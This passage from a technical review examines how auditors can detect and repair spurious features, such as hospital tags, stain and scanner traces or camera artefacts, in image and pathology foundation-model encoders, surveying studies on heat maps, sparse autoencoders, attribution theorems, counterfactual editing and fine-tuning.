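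*Aligned Training* (2026) reports that its training method also makes the dictionaries of separate runs more similar. It warns that the apparent stability of an earlier remedy, archetypal autoencoders, came from giving all the runs the same starting point.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

A feature can be missing because the autoencoder's training data contained nothing that would activate it. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a feature for refusing requests, found with chat text, did not carry over to ordinary web text. A dictionary trained on scans from one hospital may likewise have no feature for another hospital's markers, even if the encoder represents them clearly.

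Information can also be lost even when it is present in the training data. Smith and colleagues found that linear probes trained on the reconstructions did significantly worse on new kinds of harmful requests than probes trained on the original activations. The reconstructions had evidently lost some of the relevant information.

A high $R^2$ does not rule this out. The previous section used an encoder that outputs (10 × tumour, hospital), where each variable is −1 or 1 equally often. The hospital accounts for 1/101 of the variance, so a dictionary whose only feature axis is tumour would have an $R^2$ of 0.99 and contain nothing about the hospital, although a linear probe on the original representation could identify the hospital every time. The best $R^2$ that Wesp and colleagues report, 0.941, leaves almost six times as large a share of the variance unexplained.

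An auditor who has hospital labels can check for this by training a probe to predict the hospital from the remainder, $h - \hat{h}$. If the probe predicts it well, the dictionary has left out at least part of the trace, and the auditor can't conclude anything about the encoder from the absence of a hospital feature. Without labels, the auditor can fit a second dictionary to the remainder, as Wu and Che do for language models, and inspect its features too.

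## How far the explanations can be trusted

Auditors who already suspect that an encoder responds to printed markers can check for it directly. A flaw that nobody suspects is much harder to find, because the auditor has only the explanations to go by. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how well explanations work in that situation by deliberately training flawed image classifiers.

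### Flaws planted on purpose

The classifiers estimated bone age from hand X-rays, detected arthritis in knee X-rays, or recognised dog breeds. The researchers added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. For example, they put the tag "MGH" on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

To check that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many predictions switched to the class with the signal. They called a model flawed if more than 85% switched, and sound if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class.

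They then tested heat maps from four gradient-based methods, rankings of training images from influence functions, and TCAV, which measures how much a classifier's output depends on a concept the user has to specify. They compared heat maps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images, and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the scores for the hospital tag, with separate columns for one method, guided backpropagation, because it behaved differently.

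| Heat maps compared | Hands, three methods | Hands, guided backprop. | Dogs, three methods | Dogs, guided backprop. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed model on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.88 |
| Sound model on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 | 0.73–0.77 | 0.81 |
| Flawed and sound models on untagged images | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.39–0.42 | 0.64 |

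The maps highlighted the tag when a flawed model relied on it, but also when a sound model ignored it, which would raise a false alarm. For plain gradients on the dog photographs, the sound model's maps matched the tag slightly better than the flawed model's (0.76 against 0.71).

The last row represents an auditor who does not know about the tag and has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this auditor. Their scores support this well only for guided backpropagation. The other three methods had similarities of 0.35 to 0.42, which the researchers' scale counts as weak, so the two models' maps did differ. Still, an auditor normally has one model and no sound copy to compare it with, and a map of an untagged image cannot highlight a tag.

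The blurred background was harder to detect. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed it, and TCAV had trouble detecting it even when the researchers tested specifically for blur. TCAV did detect the tag and the stripes when they tested for those, and it was less prone to false alarms. For flawed models, influence functions ranked more images with the signal near the top, but an auditor would see this only by choosing an image with the signal. Audits of medical encoders may have the same difficulty as with blur, because differences in staining and scanning also spread across the whole image.

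### A detector trained on explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that an explanation may contain evidence, invisible to people, that a model is flawed. For each planted signal, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound classifiers on computer-generated images of simple shapes. They then trained a separate detector on 70 models of each kind to judge from a single explanation whether the model behind it was flawed, and tested it on the other 30 of each.

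By guessing, the detector would be right 50% of the time. With heat maps, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on one collection of shapes and 99% to 100% on the other. Both lower figures were for faint noise spread over the whole image, so even a signal without an outline left evidence in the maps. Accuracy was 68% to 89% with influential training examples and 57% to 74% with extracted concepts.

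The detector also worked on heat maps of images that lacked the signal and came from classes the signal had never accompanied, with an accuracy of at least 98% on one collection. Perfect heat maps would not reveal which model had been trained on altered images, since both models should rely only on the shape, and the detector did no better than chance on simulated perfect maps. It must therefore have picked up some side effect of training on altered images. Cardozo and colleagues agree that a person would see no obvious sign of a flaw in these maps.

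The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. The detector had been given explanations from 70 models with the flaw it was meant to detect, while an auditor usually has one model and does not know what the flaw looks like. The reply does weaken the earlier study's similarity scores. Adebayo and colleagues report that two random images have a similarity near zero, but in Cardozo and colleagues' test, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the correct map. A score of 0.4 or 0.7 can therefore mean different things for different collections of images.

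### Tests with frozen encoders

Both studies explained classifiers. *How to Probe* (2025) uses self-supervised encoders, but it trains probes on their representations and evaluates explanations of the probes' predictions. One of its measures is the share of a heat map that falls inside the box around the object, so maps again score higher when they match what people expect.

A test with planted flaws comes closer to an audit. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained classifiers on top of a frozen audio encoder to recognise five kinds of sound. In some training sets, one sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. Four of the five pairings misled the classifier, lowering its balanced accuracy by 8 to 27 percentage points when the accompanying sound was missing. The fifth, dogs with a ticking clock, had no clear effect.

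To find the flaws, the researchers silenced short pieces of each recording, measured how the prediction changed, and kept only the most important tenth. Six audio-language models described the remaining audio, and a language model condensed the descriptions of 30 recordings into five concepts per class. A concept counted if at least three of the six models supported it.

This procedure identified laughter, male speech and speaking, three of the four sounds that had misled a classifier. For the fourth, wind, it produced only "continuous sound". It did not list clocks, and it listed none of the planted sounds for classifiers trained without them. It did list "beep" and "explosion" for one of those classifiers, which had learned to recognise applause. The researchers traced "beep" to music cut off abruptly and "explosion" to dense applause that the audio models misidentified. Auditors who did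 not know the right answer would have had to investigate both.

The result is encouraging, but all the planted sounds were audible and a listener could separate them in time, so they resemble the hospital tag more than the blur. The method also needs a task, because it explains a classifier's predictions. *UNMASK* (2026), which works on text, needs one too. It looks for examples that contain a suspicious cue but lack the label that usually accompanies it, and checks whether the classifier assigns them that label unusually often.

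When a representation is explained without a downstream task, the evidence that the explanations can be trusted is mostly individual successes. Kauffmann and colleagues used similarity explanations to find that CLIP responds to logos, then confirmed it by inserting a logo, but this does not show how many other flaws the explanations missed. An experiment with planted flaws could measure that. The encoders that Stojnić and colleagues trained with known links between JPEG settings and image content would be good test cases.

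### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define a faithful explanation by two conditions. The first, agreement, requires its scores to predict what happens when someone changes the input or an internal variable. If $\Delta$ is the observed change in the output and $\hat{\Delta}$ is the change that the scores imply, then

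$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \leq \xi$$

for a chosen tolerance $\xi$. The other condition, validity, requires the changes to be of a kind that the model met in training or that its developers explicitly trained it to handle. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which builds models meant to satisfy these conditions, so the company benefits if explanations of ordinary models look unreliable. The definition is useful anyway, because it separates two ways in which an explanation can fail.

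An explanation's scores can disagree with the effect of erasing features, even for a simple model. Suppose an X-ray has a marker in each upper corner, and the model outputs 1 if it detects at least one marker and 0 otherwise. A method that treats the markers alike and gives scores that add up to the output assigns 0.5 to each marker. These scores imply that erasing one marker would lower the output to 0.5, but the output stays at 1. An auditor who erased the markers one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although erasing both lowers the output to 0.

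A probe reads the representation without changing it, so it does not establish agreement. Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, which may differ from the effect of erasing a whole marker.

### What the usual checks can miss

One common check replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot reflect what the model learned. Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, used a version of this check on neural networks that plan delivery routes. In a trained attention-based network, altering the stop that a gradient map ranked highest changed the next decision in 47% of cases. After randomisation, it did so in 27%. For a graph-based network, the figures were 49% and 12%. Part of the attention-based network's result therefore came from its architecture rather than its training. An explanation that passes this check depends on the weights,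 but it can still be poor at predicting how changes to the input affect the model's output.

Removing the highlighted features tests agreement directly, as in the insertion and deletion tests described earlier, but it can violate validity. If an auditor covers the lettering on an X-ray with a black rectangle, the representation may change because the encoder has never seen such a rectangle. Madsen and colleagues recommend using a blank that the model saw in training, which is possible for models that learned by filling in hidden parts of the input. With other encoders, an auditor can cover a patch of the same size elsewhere and check whether the representation changes as much.

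Tests for language models have tried to avoid unfamiliar inputs by removing words at random, keeping each with a probability equal to its score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this favours methods with high average scores. A method that averages 0.6 keeps about 60% of the words, and one that averages 0.3 keeps about 30%, so the first can appear better at finding the important words just because more of the text survives. Their correction raises every score to the same power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target:

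$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of word $i$, $m$ is the number of words and $\pi$ is the expected share kept. For instance, scores of 0.81 and 0.49 average 0.65, but taking their square roots first raises the average to 0.8. After this correction, no method was consistently best at identifying words sufficient for the prediction. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but the test still replaces word vectors with zeros, which may create inputs unlike those the model was trained on.

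Auditors can also compare several explanation methods, but methods that score about the same on a removal test can still give different explanations. Afifi's three methods scored within 0.02 of each other, but for the attention-based network, gradients put about 60% of the weight on vehicle capacity and customer demand, while Integrated Gradients put the largest share, over 40%, on delivery times. Removing either set of inputs can change a decision, so the test cannot show which explanation is more accurate. Retraining also affected the explanations, since networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on the most important stop about half the time. These networks are much smaller than foundation models and perform a different task, but an auditor can repeat the comparison on any encoder.

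Explanations in words need their own checks. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found that many measures used to score descriptions of neurons fail simple tests with missing or extra labels. Most studies with people measured only recall (the share of a neuron's activating inputs that the description covers) or something similar. For a neuron that responds only to dogs, the description "animals" would score perfectly on recall despite being too broad.

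A newer method, the natural-language autoencoder, has a language model describe an internal vector in words and then checks whether another model can reconstruct the vector from the description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that this check does not penalise false additions. If a description adds "at dawn" and the reconstruction ignores it, the score stays the same. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the method's developers found that specific claims in the descriptions were often made up, and they treat the descriptions as hypotheses to test in other ways.

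### A proof about attribution scores

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that attribution methods that are both complete and linear cannot reliably show how a model responds to changes in a feature. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

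The theorem concerns someone who uses a feature's score to decide between two accounts of what happens when that feature changes by up to $\delta$. For example, the output might stay constant or it might rise. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values further away than $\delta$, and that the possible models include ones that behave in either way nearby and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this requirement. Under these assumptions, every rule based on the score satisfies

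$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where both are worst cases over the possible models. A rule guaranteed to detect 90% of models that respond to a feature can therefore be guaranteed to clear at most 10% of those that do not, which is no better than guessing.

The proof works because the score depends on the model's behaviour far from the input being explained. Suppose the only feature is the brightness of a marker, which is 1 on the scan and 0 on the baseline. Two models both output 0 at brightness 0 and 1 at brightness 1, so any complete method must give the marker a score of 1 in both. But as the marker dims to 0.9, the first model's output stays at 1 while the second's falls to 0.5.

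Erasing the marker completely would lower both outputs by 1, as the score implies. The theorem does not cover this case, because the change reaches the baseline. The score's accuracy here is somewhat reassuring, because auditors usually want to know what would happen without the marker at all. But with several features, scores can also be wrong about complete removal, as in the example with two markers.

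Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image results are less relevant to audits, because the researchers asked about single pixels, while an auditor asks about regions such as a block of lettering.

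The theorem leaves several options open. Gradients correctly show whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes, and most methods work for linear models. One can also run the model on many altered inputs. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in one feature, then $n$ random trials detect an effect larger than $\varepsilon$ with a sensitivity of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

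and never raise a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five trials give a sensitivity of about 92%. The number grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 trials for ten pixels. An auditor who already suspects a particular marker can avoid this search by erasing it as a whole.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features that tend to occur together can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two marks always appear on the same scans. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on the first mark, and another run may produce an equally accurate model that relies mainly on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it is not stable. An auditor can still rank the marks for one released encoder, but the ranking may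 not hold for the next version.

### Simple features look more important

Many audit methods treat the features that account for most of a representation as the most important. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this assumption by training small networks on inputs of 32 zeros and ones. The networks had to report an easy feature, the value of one entry, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other entries was odd. They learned to report both perfectly on new inputs, with the same kind of linear classification as the last step for each.

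The representation just before that step was very uneven. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such network, in which the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. Methods based on dot products, distances or variance therefore give the easy feature about ten times the weight, although the network uses both equally well. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network still output the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one, which needed at least four directions.

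Comparisons between models can mislead for the same reason. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature.

Networks often represent easy features more strongly, partly because they learn them earlier. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in other kinds of network, with exceptions. For pictures of single objects, ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. An auditor therefore can't assume that the easiest feature is always represented most strongly.

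In a medical encoder, a printed tag might be the easy feature and a subtle sign of disease the hard one. Similarity explanations could then suggest that the encoder mostly represents tags, even if a classifier could recover the disease just as accurately. They could also miss a nuisance variable that depends on a complicated combination of features. Probes, by contrast, can detect a simple feature that the encoder did not learn in training. Lampinen and colleagues could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, so an auditor should run the same probe on an untrained encoder before attributing the feature to training.

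The bias still reflects a real risk, because a later classifier is likely to rely on the feature that dominates the similarities. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on these representations, using labels that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

### How people use heat maps

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers. They told only some participants that the models might rely on spurious signals. All participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

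| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw heat maps gave the flawed model a median rating of 3, one point below the sound model. The maps had some effect, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and no heat-map group clearly rejected the flawed model. Both medians were the same when people who saw heat maps were also warned. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV's scores rejected the flawed model, and those scores could identify the signal because the researchers had chosen it as a concept. Radiologists looking at X-rays might do better than these participants, since they know what evidence of disease looks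 like.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) summarises other user studies, in which heat maps were no more helpful than the nearest training examples for judging a model's decisions. Automatic scores for heat maps also barely predicted how useful people found them in practice. Auditors with an encoder and some reference images can easily look up nearest neighbours, so they have little reason to show reviewers heat maps alone.

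### Claims an auditor can still make

A measured effect is the safest thing to report. For example, an auditor might write that covering the lettering lowered the similarity of two X-rays from 0.9 to 0.6, while covering equally large patches elsewhere lowered it by at most 0.05. This claim does not depend on any attribution method, but it applies only to the images tested and the way they were covered. Repeating the test with a different fill for the covered areas would show whether the choice of fill affects the result.

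A probe that passes its control tasks is evidence that a representation contains information about which hospital a sample came from. If many of a sample's nearest neighbours come from the same hospital, that is evidence that samples from that hospital have similar representations. Neither result shows that a diagnostic system with learned weights will use the hospital information.

Heat maps, similarity explanations and named features can give an auditor reason to test whether an encoder responds to lettering, but they cannot establish that it does, because the maps of sound models highlighted the tag too. Maps that highlight only the lungs also cannot establish that the encoder uses nothing else. They may not show a blur or a scanner's colour cast, and the images may not contain a marker that would cause trouble at another hospital.

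Explanations from the supplier deserve extra caution because a supplier could tamper with a model or its explanations to hide a flaw. Cardozo and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned how reliable explanation methods are in adversarial settings.

An auditor can still make a negative claim if it is narrow enough for another auditor to check, such as "Adding our hospital's tag to 500 scans changed the nearest neighbour of only two." None of the evidence discussed here is enough to show that an encoder has no spurious features.

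## Confirming a flaw by editing the representation, and repairing it

An auditor can test whether a system relies on a suspect feature by changing only that feature in the representation and recording how the output changes. This gives stronger evidence than finding the feature there, because a system can receive information without using it. In the earlier toy example, removing the person from a photograph's vector sharply lowers its dot product with an unedited copy, but a classifier that uses only the fish gives the same score. The edit confirms that the person dominates similarities and shows that this classifier doesn't rely on the person.

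Kauffmann and colleagues edited the input by inserting a logo into photographs of trucks. This works for things an auditor can paste in or paint over, but it is harder to give a tissue slide another laboratory's stain or turn a side view of a train into a front view. Editing the representation requires only a direction, such as an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. However, an auditor can't see what has changed by looking at the edited vector.

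### Turning an edited vector back into an image

DiDAE (Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoder), which Bender and colleagues published in October 2026, converts the edited vector into an image. The software encodes an image as $h$ and reads off the amount $u_k$ of each dictionary feature. To edit feature $k$, it moves the vector along that feature's direction $v_k$:

$$h' = h + (u'_k - u_k)\, v_k$$

The new amount $u'_k$ is the feature's smallest or largest value in a set of validation images. If the person feature ranges from 0 to 4 in those images and is 3 in this photograph, the edit can lower it to 0 or raise it to 4. Fixed step sizes worked less well because small ones barely changed the image and large ones produced pictures unlike any real photograph.

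A diffusion model then generates the new image. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it over many steps. This model also takes the representation as an input, and its developers trained it on pairs of images and their vectors while keeping the encoder frozen. The vector does not determine every detail of a photograph, so the software first works backwards to find the noise from which the model would reproduce the original. It then runs the model forwards from that noise, with $h'$ in place of $h$. The noise carries details such as pose, layout and texture, so ideally the result is the same photograph with one property changed.

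These steps involve no classifier, so an auditor can use them before anyone has chosen a task. In one test, each image showed several three-digit numbers, and setting a single feature to zero removed the matching number and left the others intact. But the researchers kept only the pairs in which a second encoding confirmed that exactly the chosen feature had switched off, so the examples cannot show how often an edit has side effects.

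### Ranking features by the decisions they change

Once a classifier exists, DiDAE can rank features by how many of its decisions they change. The software approximates the classifier's score with a linear formula, $P(h) = w^\top h + b$, fitted so that it depends on only a few dictionary features. Those few become the candidates. An edit that moves the score towards zero changes the approximate decision if

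$$|u'_k - u_k| \geq \frac{|P(h)|}{|w^\top v_k|}$$

Suppose the score is 2, where a positive score means freight car, and each unit of a feature adds 0.5 to the score. Lowering the feature from 5 to 0 brings the score to −0.5 and changes the decision. If the feature never falls below 2 in the validation images, the score drops only to 0.5 and the software skips the edit.

The software decodes the edits that pass into images, runs the real classifier on them, and encodes them again. An edit counts as a verified flip if the classifier changes its decision and the chosen feature has moved in the intended direction in the new encoding. Because edits can add a feature as well as remove it, a marker that appears on few images can still rank high.

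Checking the decoded images changed the ranking considerably. Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats, using only fireboats with a water jet and only lifeboats without one. For the water-jet feature, 444 edits changed the approximate decision, 109 of the decoded images changed the real one, and 92 passed both checks. This feature ranked first, as it should have. A feature automatically named "hertfordshire" had the second most approximate changes, 309, but only 4 verified ones. The test was easy in one respect, because the researchers had used the same water-jet feature to select the training photographs, so the dictionary was certain to contain a direction for the flaw.

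### Freight cars and railway tracks

The next example is a linear classifier that used DINOv3 representations to distinguish freight cars from passenger cars, and nobody had planted a flaw in it. The researchers used a public dictionary of 6,144 features for CLIP and a decoder they had already trained. The dictionary and the classifier can use different encoders because the classifier only has to process the decoded images.

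The most active feature in these photographs was "trains", which doesn't explain how the classifier tells the two kinds of car apart. In the ranking, "bin" came first, "tracks" second with 40 verified flips, and graffiti third. The edited images showed that two of the automatic names were misleading. Editing "bin" changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence for the classifier to use. "Tracks" stood for a central view down a receding track, often with no car in the picture, and the classifier labeled such an empty track a freight car. Earlier researchers had already found the graffiti shortcut, but not the one based on the view down the tracks.

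The researchers repaired the classifier with counterfactual knowledge distillation. A person looks at pairs of images from before and after one feature was edited, and judges whether the edits changed real evidence or something irrelevant. This one judgement applies to all images edited along that feature. If the change was irrelevant, the edited images join the training set with their original labels. The classifier then learns that a view down the tracks is not evidence that a passenger car is a freight car.

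A single round of repair raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. The average gives equal weight to four groups, freight and passenger cars with and without tracks. The original classifier had misclassified only one of 28 freight cars with tracks and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Correcting that one freight car would raise the average by 1/(4 × 28), or 0.9 percentage points. The whole improvement is therefore about the size of one image's effect, which makes the evidence that the repair helped weaker than the evidence that the shortcut exists.

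The repair made a clearer difference to the fireboat classifier, whose accuracy on images without a water jet rose from 93.4% to 98.1%. In a test on lymph-node tissue, where the hospital was perfectly correlated with the presence of a tumour in the training data, the repair closed 35% of the gap to perfect accuracy, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points over four runs. However, that test used a classifier trained on unbiased data to judge the edited images, and an auditor would seldom have one.

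### What the decoder can add or hide

The edits to "tracks" often changed the whole scene instead of adding rails, so the classifier may have responded to the missing car or to a new background. The second encoding does not rule this out, because it confirms only that the chosen feature changed, not that the others stayed the same. An auditor could compare all the feature amounts before and after the edit and test the classifier on real photographs of empty track.

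Decoders learn from images in which some properties usually appear together. If nearly every scan with a chest drain also shows a collapsed lung, an edit meant to add a drain might also add a collapsed lung. A radiologist might notice that change, but other changes could be invisible. Stojnić and colleagues trained encoders on images generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved at the same high-quality JPEG setting. These encoders picked up traces of compression and resizing about as strongly as encoders trained on real photographs. Image generators may therefore reproduce the camera and processing traces that usually accompany each kind of content. If DiDAE's decoder does this too, an edit that replaces grass with rocks could also change the fine grain of the image, and the change in grain might flip the decision.

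Other flaws may never appear in the edited images. The decoders produced images between 64 and 256 pixels wide, which is too coarse to show a small printed letter on a full-size X-ray. One of the two methods for recovering the noise also smooths away fine detail, although the researchers did not use it for their main measurements. If DINOv3 represents something CLIP does not, no edit along a CLIP feature will isolate it.

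Bender and colleagues give the most weight to accuracy on real images after a repair. A meaningless pattern that fools several classifiers could pass their other tests, but training on it would not stop a classifier from using a real shortcut. An auditor without a classifier cannot measure this accuracy and would have to rely on controls, such as editing an unrelated feature by a similar amount and checking that the similarities of interest stay the same.

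### Pruning and blurring

Repairs differ in which part of the system they change and what information they require. Kauffmann and colleagues repaired CLIP by pruning the feature maps in one early layer that responded most strongly to text. A convolutional network such as their ResNet-50 computes many of these maps, each a grid that records where in the image a particular pattern appears. Pruning them requires access to the encoder's internals and a way to measure each map's response to text, but no retraining.

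For the defect detectors, they added a layer that blurs every image before the detector processes it. In the earlier numerical example, blurring removes the 20 points that grain added to each image's anomaly score. A sound product then scores 0 and a defective one 10, whichever resizing software is used, so the same cut-off works before and after the factory changes software.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for CLIP and F1 scores for the detectors. The changed conditions are an added logo for CLIP and the smoother resizing method for the detectors.

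| Model | Original conditions, unrepaired | Original conditions, repaired | Changed conditions, unrepaired | Changed conditions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trucks | 85.0 | 85.2 | 80.5 | 85.0 |
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The repairs recovered nearly all the losses and did no harm on these tests, but the tests were narrow. The researchers tried pruning only on trucks, where the task involves no reading, and did not report a repair of the X-ray encoder whose reliance on printed annotations prompted the study. A pruned CLIP might do worse at reading road signs. Blurring could also hide a hairline scratch, and the detectors' results cover only five products.

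### Projecting out a direction

An auditor who has only the vectors can still remove a direction from them. If $v$ has length 1, the projection

$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\, v$$

leaves nothing along $v$ and does not change anything perpendicular to it. It needs an estimate of the direction, either from a dictionary or from examples with and without the feature. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Finding and removing Clever Hans*, use the more general idea of inserting layers that stop an unwanted feature from spreading further through a network. They also propose fine-tuning as an alternative.

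Projection fails when the representation contains the same information in several directions. Suppose an encoder outputs (tumour, stain colour, stain depth), and both colour and depth differ between hospitals. If we remove colour, a classifier can still identify the hospital from depth. Projection can also remove part of the tumour signal. If the estimated hospital direction is (0.6, 0.8) in a two-number representation and the tumour direction is (1, 0), projection turns the tumour direction into (0.64, −0.48) and shortens it from 1 to 0.8.

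Bender and colleagues compared projection with training on edited images, using the same linear classifiers. They measured gain, the share of the gap to perfect group accuracy that a repair closes. On synthetic squares, where background brightness was the shortcut, the gain was 53.4% for projection and 84.7% for edited images. For hair colour in photographs of faces, where sex was the shortcut, the gains were 22.6% and 70.6%. They attribute the difference to information spread over redundant directions. This redundancy may also partly explain why masking scanner features in the pathology encoder described earlier helped so little. However, projection repairs the vector for every later use, while training on edited images repairs only the classifier being trained.

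### A linear layer against camera traces

Stojnić and colleagues add a trained linear layer $g$ after the frozen encoder. They re-save ImageNet photographs at different JPEG settings, so the labels for the trace cost nothing, and then alternate between two kinds of training. With $g$ fixed, a classifier $q$ learns to predict the JPEG setting from $g(h)$. With $q$ fixed, the layer learns to make that prediction fail. Leaving out any weights between its terms, the layer's loss is

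$$-\,g(h)^\top h \;+\; g(h)^\top g(h') \;-\; H\big(q(g(h))\big)$$

where $h'$ is the representation of another photograph with the same setting. The first term keeps the new vector close to the old one, and the second pushes apart photographs that share a setting. $H$ is the entropy of the prediction, which is highest when $q$ gives every setting the same probability.

The layer reduced the traces and their effect on recognition in encoders trained with captions, with class labels and on images alone. Accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed the same or rose slightly. On drawings, sketches and corrupted photographs, many encoders improved, especially those with the strongest traces, but DINOv2 sometimes got worse. Its traces were already relatively weak, so the layer had less to correct and could still disturb other information.

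A linear layer may weaken a trace without removing it. If the layer shrinks the trace to a hundredth of its size, a later classifier can restore it by making the corresponding weight a hundred times larger. Nearest-neighbour search cannot do this because it has no weights to adjust, and a classifier fitted to few examples is less likely to learn such a large weight. Because a later classifier can recover a weakened trace, an auditor should test the repaired vectors with a newly trained probe, and preferably also with a nonlinear one.

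Developers who are still training an encoder can instead distort the colours of the training images and blur them, which roughly halved the effect of the traces in an experiment described earlier. The same distortions raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0% and on artistic renditions from 34.5% to 37.7%. They slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the gains outweigh that loss for anyone who expects unfamiliar images.

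### Fine-tuning pathology encoders

Fine-tuning changes the encoder's parameters. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) describes SPECTRA, a method that needs images of the same tissue made with different stains and scanners, but no diagnoses. The researchers used a public collection with 13 stains and seven scanners, which gives 91 versions of each of 16,278 locations. They trained on 50 versions and kept the other 41 for testing.

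In each training step, the encoder receives 900 locations in two versions and has to match each picture from one version to the picture of the same location in the other. All 900 candidates come from the same scanner and stain, so recognising the scanner does not help, and the encoder has to use the tissue. SPECTRA trains small added components, with less than 5% as many parameters as the encoder, and then merges them into it. The best results came after only 100 to 200 steps.

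This raised the PathoROB robustness index, which measures whether a sample's neighbours share its biology or its hospital, by between 0.048 and 0.366 for seven encoders. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, published in July, had reported similar gains for ten. Five encoders appear in both studies:

| Encoder | Before | After the July method | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
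| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Weak encoders gained the most, and four of the five ended at almost the same level. The July study also examined clusters of lymph-node images from five hospitals not used in the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's clusters matched the hospitals with a score of 0.46 and the presence of cancer with a score of 0.00, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After fine-tuning, the hospital score was 0.01 and the cancer score was 0.67.

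Most other test results improved as well. SPECTRA slightly raised the average accuracy of predicting gene activity for all seven encoders, and raised their average AUROC over 38 slide classification tasks by 0.009 to 0.038. The July method raised the average score on 63 slide-level tasks for all ten encoders, from 54.9 to 56.6. But an average can rise even when results that matter to a particular user get worse. For example, UNI2-h's AUROC for HER2 status, which guides breast cancer treatment, fell from 66.6% to 63.8% in one collection.

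SPECTRA had two more systematic drawbacks. For four of the seven encoders, the confidence that classifiers reported matched their accuracy less closely. Classification also got worse on TCGA-uniform, a set of images from The Cancer Genome Atlas, in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. In that archive, the codes for where samples came from are tied to particular cancers, so the original encoders may have scored well by recognising the source, and losing that ability would be a success. But the encoders may equally have lost useful biological information. Matching differently stained images could cause this, because they show neighbouring slices of tissue and not exactly the same cells. Tests at hospitals with no link between source and disease would help to separate these explanations, which the SPECTRA study could not do.

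The index makes the results look slightly better than they are, because the researchers also used it to decide when to stop training. They also point out that others cannot repeat the July study's method because it does not describe its training data or objective, although its developers released two of the repaired encoders.

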